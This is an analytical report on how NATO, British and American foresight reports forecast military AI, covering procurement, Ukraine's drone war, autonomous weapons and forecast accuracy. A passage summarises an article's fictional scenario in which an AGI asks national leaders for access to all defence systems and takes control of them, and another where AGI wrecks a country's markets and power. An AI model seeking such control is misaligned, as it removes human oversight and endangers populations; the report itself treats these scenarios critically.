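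These figures support the claim that China was catching up, but they are weak evidence of which country has the better military AI. A widely cited paper may have no military use, and a company may keep its best methods secret. The organisation also claimed, without citing a source, that "nearly all Chinese research" pursues specific national security goals. This is hard to believe, because Chinese scientists publish on subjects as varied as rice and heart disease.

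### AI progress, Ukraine or a new format?

Progress in AI is the most likely reason the plateau disappeared from the forecast. The language models that followed GPT-3 made it hard to argue that research was stalling, and they led to the new passages on generative AI. They are probably also why the scientists no longer called AGI unlikely, although a shorter report for senior leaders might have left out such a technical judgement anyway.

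NATO's quantum computing forecasts provide a rough check on this explanation. In 2020 Reding and Eaton thought widely available, general-purpose quantum computers were at least 15 to 20 years away. In 2025 the NATO Science & Technology Organization cited experts who expected "reliable quantum computing capacity" by 2029. The descriptions differ, but they suggest that NATO's scientists had become more optimistic about technology in general. Some of their greater confidence in AI may therefore have had little to do with ChatGPT.

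The war in Ukraine had a more limited influence. When NATO launched the 2023 edition, it linked the report to the war and said that new technologies were transforming how wars are fought and won. The 2025 edition describes the Russian cyber attack on Ukrainian command systems before the 2022 invasion. It also argues that large numbers of simple weapons are sometimes enough, and cites Replicator, an American programme to buy thousands of cheap autonomous systems. But the war gave NATO stronger evidence for an idea it already had, since Reding and Eaton had predicted swarms of low-cost drones in 2020, citing the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities.

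The timing of the editions also suggests that the war did not make NATO's scientists expect faster change overall. In 2020 they wrote that AI and autonomy were already disrupting military capabilities or would do so within five to ten years. The Alphen Group's *NATO Technology Trends 2023-2043* (2023), a commentary by a network of defence specialists, quotes nearly the same wording from the 2023 edition, which appeared 13 months after the invasion. The five-to-ten-year window had therefore moved from 2025-2030 to 2028-2033.

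The description of AI as a race probably owes as much to politics as to AI itself. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024), a broader study of the security environment up to 2043, assumes that the present attitudes of NATO's rivals will last. The study relied mainly on scenarios and wide consultation, and the command's *Navigating the Future* (2024) adds that it also used AI to help scan for new trends. The same command helped with the 2025 technology outlook. Forecasters who assume lasting rivalry are likely to describe any important technology as a contest, however fast it is improving.

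The ratings, however, disappeared because the format changed. The scientists replaced a list of technologies with six broad trends, wrote for senior leaders and put their detailed recommendations in a classified volume. These changes don't show that they became more or less confident about AI. But no public NATO forecast written with knowledge of ChatGPT gives dates for AI, and the March 2020 table is still the most specific forecast available.

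## Why do the reports expect armed forces to change gradually, and is the reasoning sound?

The reports expect gradual change mainly because armed forces take years to buy equipment and learn to use it. This reasoning is sound for ships, aircraft and other complex weapons in peacetime. It is weaker for software and cheap drones, which Ukraine adopted quickly once its survival depended on them. It is also little help in predicting what would happen if AI began to improve much faster.

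### The argument in five premises

No report sets out the whole argument in one place. Its premises are spread over British and American reports published between 2021 and 2026.

| Premise | Where it appears | What it would slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons take years to develop and buy | GST 7 | The arrival of new equipment |
| New technology needs new doctrine (ways of fighting) to have its full effect | *The Future of the Battlefield* | The benefit from equipment a force already has |
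| AI makes mistakes when conditions are confusing | *The Future of the Battlefield* | The transfer of decisions to machines |
| Opponents find counters, often cheap ones | *The Future of the Battlefield*, GST 7, FOEs 2040 | Lasting advantage |
| Old and new equipment stay in use together | GST 7, FOEs 2040 | The replacement of existing forces |

These premises support different conclusions. Slow procurement delays a weapon's arrival, whereas an opponent's countermeasures only shorten the advantage the weapon brings. An army could change its drones every three months and still gain no lasting advantage if its enemy did the same.

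### Buying weapons and learning to use them

GST 7 bases its forecast of gradual change on "long lead-in times" for developing and buying equipment. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who interviewed officials, manufacturers and Ukrainian soldiers, gives some American examples in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). One is the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that the US Navy ordered in 2012. It flew a year later, but the Pentagon spent another six years developing and testing it before clearing it for operations in 2019. In 2024 the Navy decided to get rid of it.

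Cheap systems can suffer the same delays. In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver thousands of expendable autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause of the delay. The programme was funded from the armed services' existing budgets, and the services insisted on their usual contracts and chose the aircraft by committee.

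But lead times can be short. In the summer of 2025 a small American company, SpektreWorks, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. Less than a year later, US forces were using it in combat against Iran. The drone was simple and its design had already worked in other wars, so the Pentagon had much less to test than with a new helicopter. The premise in GST 7 therefore holds best for the complex equipment that takes up most of a defence budget.

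The National Intelligence Council wrote in 2021 that how forces use new weapons would be "just as important as the technologies themselves" and would help determine whether a breakthrough was revolutionary or only improved on existing methods.

The US Army's experience with drones and helicopters supports this. In Iraq in 2006, a unit called Task Force ODIN paired drones with Apache attack helicopters and kept changing its methods and equipment as it learned. The officer who commanded the brigade told Steckler that missions succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 per cent when they worked together. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this by giving Apache squadrons an older drone, the Shadow, to scout for the pilots. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that an Apache could handle. Some units went to war without their Shadows,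 but the Army kept the arrangement until 2025.

The two efforts used similar technology and had very different results, as one would expect if the council's argument is right. But the second failed partly because officers had little incentive to report that it wasn't working. So part of the delay that foresight teams attribute to doctrine is due to management, and a government could shorten it.

### Mistakes, counters and mixed forces

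The council's warning about AI in confusing conditions still applied in 2026. According to Steckler, the best object-recognition software that fits on a small drone performs about 30 per cent worse than the laboratory version, because the drone can carry only a small processor and battery. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. The driverless-taxi company Waymo has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and it still employs people to advise the cars remotely. No army has comparable data about a battlefield, and the enemy is also trying to disguise what is there.

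Software can be useful even if it does only part of the job. With "terminal guidance", a human pilot chooses a target, and the software steers the drone to it if jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot has already judged that the vehicle is a Russian tank and not a burnt-out wreck, so the software only has to keep it in view for the last part of the flight. The council's premise is therefore a good reason to expect slow progress towards weapons that fight alone, but it does little to show that armed forces will adopt AI slowly for narrower tasks.

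Strong evidence also supports the premise about counters. The National Intelligence Council wrote that the more one side gains from its communications, the harder the other will try to disrupt them. This has happened in Ukraine, where both armies learned to jam the radio links between drones and pilots. They then began flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, and some manufacturers added guidance software so that a drone could finish its attack without a link.

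Each of these counters removed an advantage, but it also gave the other side a reason to adopt something new. Counters are therefore a reason to doubt that AI will give one country a permanent lead, but they don't imply that change will be slow. In Ukraine, they have probably made it faster.

Old and new equipment do stay in use together. GST 7 expects most states to combine expensive platforms with dispersed forces that are harder to destroy. Ukraine fires millions of artillery shells a year alongside its drones, and it also wanted F-16 fighters, a 1970s design. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine could have them, and the first arrived in August 2024.

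However, equipment lists can hide a large change. Suppose an army owned 500 tanks in 2021 and still owns 500 in 2026, but keeps them several kilometres behind the front because drones destroy any that come closer. The list looks the same, although the army has stopped using tanks to break through enemy lines. A foresight team that measures what forces own will therefore see slower change than one that measures how they fight.

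### Ukraine as a test case

GST 7 allows for faster change when "major combat operations" force it. Ukraine tests how large that exception is.

Before the 2022 invasion, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. It has since been able to cut this to as little as two weeks because cheap drones are easy to abandon. When equipment fails at the front, one soldier told Steckler, "we simply stop using it". By October 2025 Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day, or more than three million a year at that rate.

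Senior commanders had not planned this. Some at first resisted first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera, because they seemed too primitive. They later resisted fibre-optic drones for the same reason. They accepted both because front-line units needed them to avoid losing more territory. Their doctrine changed during the war, although a pilot still needs about three months to become even minimally effective.

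AI spread mostly as a cheap addition to existing drones. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for $300. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

The module is in demand because it saves money. If a drone costs $700 and 15 per cent of them reach their targets, the army spends about $4,700 for each one that does. If the module adds $300 to the price and raises the share to 75 per cent, the army spends about $1,300. Precision remained low, so drones that reached their targets did not always destroy them, but an army short of money would still want the module.

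Full autonomy came much more slowly. Steckler reported in August 2026 that every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needed at least one pilot, and that some needed a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and kept recruiting. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the progress of drone swarms "overstated". Ukraine's experience therefore contradicts the premise about procurement, at least for simple weapons in a war for survival, but supports the premise about AI's mistakes.

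Defenders of the gradual view can reply that this fast adoption did not decide the war. The National Intelligence Council expected new weapons to make combat deadlier but not more decisive, and more than four years after the invasion neither side had won. Neither side kept a technical lead for long. Both have used Nvidia's Jetson processors to run AI on drones, for example, though Russia has to get them through unofficial suppliers.

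This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to bring quick victories, but the way a war is fought can change very quickly even when the war is indecisive. Armies on the Western Front fought quite differently in 1917 than in 1914, although the front line hardly moved for most of that time. Drones may also have produced a decisive result by preventing a defeat, since a small country with a powerful neighbour would regard survival as decisive. A soldier told Steckler, "We only stand thanks to drone pilots," although one soldier's opinion proves little.

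Other countries might find it hard to copy Ukraine even in wartime. A worker at one Ukrainian drone manufacturer earns about $500 a month, a tenth of what a comparable American earns, and Ukraine can buy Chinese parts that US rules keep out of American weapons. Steckler expects a major war to quickly remove political and bureaucratic obstacles, but not shortages of batteries, rare earth minerals and older types of chip. Rushing production can also make weapons unreliable. In the Second World War, the United States put the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing, and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy. War therefore speeds up approval more than production, but the exception in GST 7 does not distinguish between the two.

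### Software spreads without a war

The exception may also be too narrow, because software can reach a whole force in peacetime. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. A navy usually has to choose one design for a new ship, but the Pentagon could try four companies' models at once and drop any that performed poorly. According to *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan, 2026), it had provided advanced AI tools to millions of personnel by March 2026.

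The 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows what such software can and cannot change. The Pentagon's Maven system helps analysts find and process targets. An official said that computer vision, which recognises objects in images, had raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. The number reached 5,000 after Claude, Anthropic's language model, was added.

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, far fewer than the software could process. Something other than target processing now limited the pace of strikes, perhaps the supply of aircraft and bombs, the time commanders needed to approve strikes, or the number of targets worth hitting. Steckler concluded that AI had made the air campaign faster and larger without bringing strategic success or changing how the United States fights. Maven was also nine years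 old by then, and the Pentagon had spent years building it before adding Claude.

Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, explains why armed forces might still adopt AI faster than civilian organisations. A hospital that buys faulty diagnostic software may face lawsuits, so its managers have reason to wait. A defence ministry worries more about a rival getting ahead. Taxpayers pay for its failed projects, civilians in war zones suffer from many of its mistakes, and secrecy hides some of these failures and mistakes.

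American policy reinforces these incentives. Sullivan notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". The strategy also orders a review of the resources for any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI. GST 7 describes no comparable pressure from above, since it treats combat as the main thing that could speed up adoption.

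However, orders cannot make commanders trust AI. In 2024, when the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship's captain postponed an AI software update because of doubts about relying on it in combat. Although the update needed no long procurement programme, its adoption still depended on the captain's willingness to use it.

### If AI speeds up its own development

The most serious objection is that AI research could speed up. The argument for gradual change assumes that AI comes from outside the armed forces and improves at a moderate rate. Some of its premises might fail if AI systems began to do much of the research needed to improve AI, and then to design weapons.

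*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and considers its arrival plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. The paper reports an argument that automated research could produce "wonderweapons" too quickly for enemies to adapt. This would undermine the premise about counters, because the war could be over before they were ready. AGI might also cope with the confusing conditions that defeat present systems.

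Faster research would shorten procurement less than one might expect. Suppose a missile takes six years to design, three to test and two to put into production, a total of 11 years. If AI cut the design work to six months and changed nothing else, the missile would still take five and a half years. AI could also speed up the later stages through better simulations and more automated factories, but somebody would still have to fire test missiles and build the production line. The time savings would be greatest for weapons made mostly of software, such as cyber attack tools.

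Negele and colleagues think a few wonderweapons may have existed, such as the tank and stealth technology, but that sudden shifts in military advantage are historically rare. Some writers expect AGI to produce victories like the Gulf War of 1991, when a technologically superior coalition crushed Iraq's large army. Critics answer that Iraq's army also had poor training, weak command and low morale. If they are right, the war supports the premise about doctrine, even though it is the favourite example of victory through technology.

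*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article published by Marine Corps University Press, is much less cautious. It predicts AGI within a decade and an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought. In its example, an AI system that can write an original doctoral thesis in a month makes 1,000 copies of itself, and each copy writes another thesis. The system uses the results to improve itself, and the cycle speeds up.

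Zweibelson also describes a way to win wars that hardly depends on procurement. An AGI could flood a country with convincing fakes, wreck its financial markets and shut down its power supply until people no longer knew what was true. Soldiers might never leave their barracks. The attack would use existing civilian networks, so the attacker would not have to wait 15 years for a new ship. None of the five premises adequately covers this case, though defenders could still find countermeasures, such as disconnecting important networks.

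But Zweibelson has little evidence about how governments would adopt AGI. In the article's fictional opening, an American AGI asks the country's leaders for access to all defence systems and takes control of them in May 2030. The leaders would have to agree, and engineers would have to connect thousands of systems that now often cannot share data. A government might do this if it feared that China was about to do the same. Zweibelson assumes that it would, within about three and a half years of the first AGI, and leaves out the arguments over testing, law and trust that have slowed much smaller changes.

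### Disagreements about capability and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known case for slow diffusion. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies gradually. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories around them. A commentary published by O'Reilly summarizes their view as adoption, not innovation, setting the pace of technological change. GST 7 makes much the same assumption about armed forces.

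However, the ministry could not simply cite Narayanan and Kapoor in its support, because, as Sullivan points out, they treat military AI as an exception with "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also argues that nobody can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone, because those effects come from how people use it. This is a reason to be cautious about any confident forecast, including one of gradual change.

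The comparison with electricity also leaves open how quickly armed forces will change. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, made a similar comparison in 2018 but thought military uses might spread quickly, because private companies were developing much of the technology. Rapid spread would limit the advantage of whichever country moved first. This is close to what happened with drones in Ukraine, where both sides changed quickly and neither gained a lasting lead.

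Some of these writers disagree about how fast AI will improve, others about how fast armed forces will use it.

| Question | Kind of pace | Main views | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | Capability | Zweibelson: within a decade or less. Negele and colleagues: plausibly 2030–2040, or earlier | How much AI research proceeds without human help |
| Would AGI give one country a sudden military lead? | Both | Zweibelson: yes. Negele and colleagues: possible, but such shifts are rare | Time from a new design to a weapon in service |
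| How fast will forces adopt AI software? | Adoption | Sullivan: faster than civilian organisations. Steckler: trust and training will slow it | Share of units that use it in operations |
| How fast will forces adopt autonomous drones? | Both | Steckler: slowly in peacetime, faster but still with obstacles in a major war | Number of drones that one pilot can control |

Armed forces could change gradually even if AI advances quickly, so writers on opposite sides can both be right. AGI could arrive in 2032, as Zweibelson's forecast allows, and most navies could still be using ships from the 2010s in 2040.

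The two kinds of pace also affect each other, but how much depends on what is holding a force back. Ukraine has to train tens of thousands of pilots because its drones cannot fly whole missions alone. If better AI let one pilot control 20 drones, Ukraine could use many more drones without training more people. Better AI would do less for a navy whose main problem was a shortage of shipyard workers. A planner therefore needs to know whether the main constraint is skill, trust, money or factory space before judging how much a breakthrough in AI would matter.

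### Does the way the reports are made put them behind?

Long production times make the reports out of date, as GST 7 shows. Its team was working on it during the COVID-19 lockdowns, had early findings ready for a government review in 2023 and published it in September 2024. The executive summary describes the world "five years later" than the 2018 edition, which suggests that it was written in 2023. Another passage predicts that solar power will become the main source of renewable energy "by 2024", the year the report came out.

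The AI pages are more out of date than the timetable required. Of the 25 works they cite, 14 date from 2020 or 2021, and the newest is from October 2023, 11 months before the report was published. The same chapter cites figures on nuclear reactors from April 2024, and the chapter on conflict cites newspaper articles on Russian arms production from January and February 2024. The team was therefore still adding new sources in the spring of 2024, but apparently none about AI.

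This may be because GST 7 mentions AI by name in only one of its 22 trends, and that trend, society's growing dependence on AI, is about adoption. An editor checking that trend in early 2024 would have found that it still held, however much the latest language models had improved. None of the 22 trends is about how capable AI will become, so no one had to revise the text when a better model came out.

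Being out of date matters for a particular claim in a report only if newer evidence would have changed it. The report uses an old name for Google's chatbot, but this does not affect its argument. Its cautious remark about AI that could improve its own software would probably have been stronger with sources from 2024. The forecast of gradual military change is based on procurement times and tight budgets, so newer articles about language models would have given the team little reason to alter it.

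FOEs 2040 provides a rough check, because the Ministry of Defence published it 18 months later. By then, newer information had changed the ministry's view of AI much more than its view of how armed forces adopt it. This suggests that out-of-date sources did not cause the forecast of gradual change. It does not show that the forecast is right, since the ministry may have carried the same assumption from one report to the next.

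The lag matters most for the parts of war that change fastest. GST 7 came out 11 months after its newest AI source. In that time, a Ukrainian manufacturer could have taken more than 20 successive versions of a drone through a two-week approval process. A report that takes years to write can't keep up with that, but it could state when each chapter was last checked. Planners would then know that the pages on AI were almost a year old and look elsewhere for newer evidence.

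## How accurate have the reports been about AI and the speed of change?

The reports have mostly been right about the direction of change in military technology but less reliable about its timing. They tended to expect advances in AI and the first uses of new kinds of weapons to come later than they did, but they overestimated how quickly robots would replace soldiers. These judgments depend on a good deal of interpretation, because many of the reports' statements are worded so that no event could prove them wrong.

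### Why the reports are hard to score

Words such as "could" and "may" cause much of the difficulty in judging the reports' accuracy. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council wrote that swarms of unmanned vehicles "could communicate with each other and adjust their tactics". Even if swarms don't do this by 2040, the council won't have been wrong, because it said only that they could.

Scenarios are even harder to score because they have no probabilities. Most of the reports' target years are also still in the future, and the four American editions whose target years have arrived contain little about AI.

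Accuracy matters to planners who order ships and aircraft, because they need dates. Defenders of the reports could still argue that it is the wrong test. *Are you ready for the trends that will shape tomorrow* (2018), a blog post about GST 6, called that edition "an aid to thinking about the future".

The Ministry of Defence's GST 7 describes several technologies, including "automated and autonomous capabilities", as likely to become "an increasing feature" of military operations by 2055. This wording is so loose that one more autonomous drone in 2055 than in 2024 would make the forecast true. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard, the "clairvoyance test", under which someone who could see the future should be able to tell whether a forecast came true without asking what it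 meant.

This version comes much closer to passing: "There is a 70 per cent chance that, by the end of 2035, at least five countries will have used, in combat, weapons that chose their targets after launch, without a person approving each attack." Anyone can then work out its Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is 0.7², or 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.25.

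However, the new version leaves out surveillance, lasers and software for commanders, which the ministry's sentence also covered. The forecast would count as correct if five countries each used such a weapon once, even if war had hardly changed. Some countries might also use the weapons in secret. A foresight team could reduce these problems by publishing several narrow forecasts beside the broad sentence, such as one about the number of countries and another about the share of attacks.

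### Twelve statements and what happened

The table below covers statements from 2003 to 2024. Three come from the National Intelligence Council's *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008), which SRI Consulting Business Intelligence prepared for that year's *Global Trends*. Despite its title, the report discusses military robots.

A forecast counts as "too early" if its date passed before the development arrived, and "too late" if the development arrived in less than half the forecast time. The halfway mark is arbitrary, but without a cutoff, a forecast that something would happen "by 2045" would count as right even if it happened a year after the report came out.

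| Publisher | Statement | Date implied | Position by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence, 2003 | Remotely controlled weapon systems are probably widely armed | 2015 | Several countries had armed drones by 2015 | Right |
| Ministry of Defence, 2003 | AI may be able to make tactical decisions without people | 2030 | Some drones can choose targets of a set type | Untestable ("may") |
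| Ministry of Defence, 2007 | AI is likely to enable lethal force without human intervention | About 2036 | A Russian drone apparently did this in July 2026 | Right |
| National Intelligence Council, 2008 | Armed forces will use unmanned systems with much more autonomy | 2025 | Software steered many drones to their targets | Right |
| National Intelligence Council, 2008 | Truly intelligent robots are unlikely | 2025 | No robot had a person's range of abilities | Right |
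| National Intelligence Council, 2008 | Terrorists could use unmanned systems | 2025 | Islamic State used armed drones in 2016 | Too late |
| Ministry of Defence, 2014 | Robots begin to replace infantry in some rich countries (view of "some experts") | 2024 | No rich country had replaced infantry units with robots | Too early |
| Ministry of Defence, 2014 | Callers probably cannot tell an automated operator from a person | 2045 | AI voices can pass as human in short calls | Too late |
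| NATO, 2020 | Autonomous systems are fully mature | 2025 | Ukraine's drones still needed pilots | Too early |
| National Intelligence Council, 2021 | Lethal weapons that choose their own targets are "possible" | 2040 | A Russian drone apparently did this in July 2026 | Too late |
| Ministry of Defence, 2024 | AI is likely to surpass humans on image-based tasks | 2030 | Ahead on some tests, unreliable in battle | Untestable (which tasks?) |
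| Ministry of Defence, 2024 | AI that writes or develops its own software is "not an implausible development" | "Longer term", up to 2055 | AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code | Too late for writing code |

The forecasts whose dates were too late were about software or someone's first use of a weapon, while those whose dates were too early were about machines replacing soldiers or working without pilots. This makes sense because a first attack needs only one working drone, but replacing infantry takes thousands of reliable machines and an army willing to trust them.

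The 2007 and 2021 statements about autonomous killing receive different verdicts, although the same event decides both. The 2007 British report called autonomous killing likely within about 30 years, and it happened after 19. The 2021 American report was written with far more evidence of progress in AI, but it called autonomous killing only possible within 19 years, when it was five years away.

The 2008 forecast about intelligent robots was right, but partly for the wrong reason. SRI's analysts named AI as the main barrier and expected sensors, motors and other hardware to be ready by 2025. By then AI models could write essays and computer programs, but robots still struggled with ordinary physical work.

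The American forecasts about civilian machines also have a mixed record. The 2008 edition forecast that robots would be able to take some service jobs by 2025, according to Computerworld's *Agency sees robots replacing humans*, but few customers order food from one. The 2012 edition's forecasts for 2030 included self-driving cars, according to The Washington Times (2012). Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, though most cars still need a driver.

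A different choice of statements could make the reports look more or less accurate. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* warns that believers in long-range forecasting list old forecasts that came true, while sceptics list failures. The table also leaves out claims that are too vague to classify, such as the view of SRI's analysts that the United States was likely to remain the world leader in military robots until 2025. American forces have since used an attack drone copied from an Iranian one, but "leader" might refer to research, spending or the number of drones in service.

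The 2008 study had one advantage over the later *Global Trends* scenarios because it used the speed of technical progress as one of the two variables behind its robotics scenarios. In "Niche Products", AI research moves too slowly and companies give up on advanced robots. In "Autonomous World", a breakthrough in AI makes robots common. The study also listed signs to watch for, such as a toy robot that can fetch an object, so a reader in 2015 could have checked which scenario was closest without waiting until 2025.

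### Image recognition and self-coding AI

Someone judging the forecast about images in 2030 could find it right or wrong depending on the task they choose. Software was already better than people at sorting photographs when GST 7 came out, but it can still be fooled in the field.

The remark about self-coding AI combines AI writing code for the companies that build it, which already happens, with AI developing itself without people. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). But a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, so its AI was not yet developing itself without people. The ministry's "longer term" was a poor description of when AI would write code, though it may yet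 prove fair for AI that develops itself.

### Have lethal autonomous weapons arrived?

On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and several other attacks, and concluded that Russia was letting AI choose the final target.

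The investigators found no antenna through which a pilot could have steered the drone, according to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), a newsletter article based on reporting by The New York Times. They did find a small Nvidia computer with unencrypted object-recognition software, so they could read which objects it was set to detect, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026). Russian forces had sent the drone to the petrol station, where the software was supposed to find and attack propane tanks, but the drone missed them.

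This evidence comes from one side in the war, but it is physical and fairly detailed. Staples reports that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, regards the computer's Nvidia chip as "the best proof" of Russian tests of autonomous targeting. But drones with human pilots also use such chips, so the readable code and the missing antenna are stronger evidence.

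It is less clear how much the drone decided. The broadest description is in the title of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, but people had chosen the place and the type of target, and the software picked out a particular tank. The drone still meets the usual definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, because nobody approved the final choice. It is far less autonomous than the machines the National Intelligence Council imagined in 2021, which would "roam the battlefield" and make their own decisions.

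The US National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040* in March 2021. That same month, a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones, among other weapons, against retreating troops the year before. These drones can attack without a link to an operator, but the panel did not make clear whether they had chosen their targets or killed anyone.

Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, relays the second claim, a Ukrainian one, from a New Scientist interview with the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi. He described an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which drones lost contact with their operators on entering an area, then searched for targets and attacked them. People later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there. The date is uncertain because Kokhanovskyi placed the experiment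 during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and the main one was in 2023, three years before the interview. As a developer, he also has an interest in claiming to be first.

Choosing one of these cases over another barely changes how accurate the council looks, since all of them happened at least 13 years before 2040. If the Libyan drones did choose their own targets, the council predicted for 2040 something that had already happened. But Ukraine is still debating Kokhanovskyi's method and has not adopted it widely, so the council's picture of autonomous weapons roaming a battlefield could still take until 2040.

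### What reviewers found in earlier editions

Before it began work on the 2012 edition of *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council commissioned an academic study of the four earlier editions. The council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works* summarises the results. The reviewers found that the council had been right about the direction of national power, "China up, Russia down", but that China's power had "consistently increased faster than expected". They also had a strong impression that the four editions together tended towards "underestimation of the rates of change".

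The reviewers thought that the word "trends" implied more continuity than change. They asked for more discussion of crises and sudden breaks, and suggested war games to explore how governments might react at a turning point. They also criticised the council for giving too little attention to ideology and for assuming that the United States would stay at the centre of world affairs.

The review summary is the most direct official evidence that *Global Trends* underestimated the speed of change. However, it gives no figures for how many forecasts the reviewers checked or how large the errors were, and its example is the rise of a country, not AI. A team that extends existing trends would probably make a similar mistake about AI. The council knew about the problem by 2012, but none of the scenarios it published in 2021 had AI improving much faster than expected.

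Gregory Treverton, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, reached a similar view. In June 2021 he wrote that the 2000 edition had done "pretty well" in its forecasts for 2015, but with "too much straight-line projection". He thought the 2021 edition really looked only five to ten years ahead, and wanted it to include unlikely but important events. His examples, none of which involved AI, included the collapse of Russia and the use of a nuclear weapon.

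Treverton also pointed out that an earlier edition had described a possible pandemic much like COVID-19, which still came as a surprise. Even an accurate report can therefore leave its readers unprepared.

Some forecasts were wrong about more than the speed of change. The Atlantic Council relayed a list by Joshua Foust, a security analyst, of failed forecasts from the 1997 edition. One was that precision weapons would make conflicts smaller and less costly by 2010. The weapons did become more precise, but the United States fought long and expensive wars in Iraq and Afghanistan during much of the 2000s. The forecast was more accurate about the technology than about its effect on war, and forecasts about AI could fail in the same way.

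Independent scholars have rarely studied such reports. James Wirtz and Roger George assessed the 2008 edition and identified several analytical biases, according to *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (2022), Political Science Quarterly's page for a discussion of their work. They wrote that scholars and intelligence officers had spent "relatively little time" studying why some long-range forecasts succeed and others fail.

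*Global Strategic Trends* appears to have had no comparable public review. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the fourth edition drew on lessons from "contemporary events", but that is different from checking the accuracy of its own forecasts, such as the 2003 edition's forecasts for 2015.

### How well do experts forecast decades ahead?

Tetlock and colleagues have tested forecasts over periods as long as those in the government reports. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, and back the claim with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to borders, including secessions. They chose these subjects because both change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

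By 2022 the researchers could score all the answers. Over 25 years, the event asked about had happened for five of the 42 nuclear questions (12 per cent) and nine of the 40 border questions (23 per cent).

| Subject | Specialists' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists' error on nuclear weapons was 40 per cent lower than the other forecasters'. They also did better than a simple rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though the rule used the true rate, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialist knowledge made no significant difference. Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell over time on both subjects, with errors growing 2.5 times faster on borders.

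The study is small and describes its faults openly. The forecasters spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3 per cent had to answer zero. Zeros made up 65 per cent of the answers.

A published comment, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), argues that expertise "appears overrated" because it did not help on more than half the questions. It suggests that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the subject is technical and a well-informed newspaper reader will miss important details. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up to the study, confirms that the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons held for all three periods.

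AI is also a technical subject, which is a reason to ask people who build or study it. But a nuclear programme usually takes many years, while an AI company can release a much better model within months. The results therefore give more reason to trust forecasts about things that change slowly, such as how many crewed warships a navy will have in 2045, than forecasts about what AI will be able to do by then.

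Tetlock and colleagues also find that people often underestimate how quickly a small yearly risk adds up, which matters for any report that looks decades ahead. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that a sudden advance in AI will upset the military balance, and the years are independent, the chance of this happening at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53 per cent. A foresight team that thinks of the event as a 3 per cent risk may leave it out of the scenarios, even though it is slightly more likely than not to happen over the whole period.

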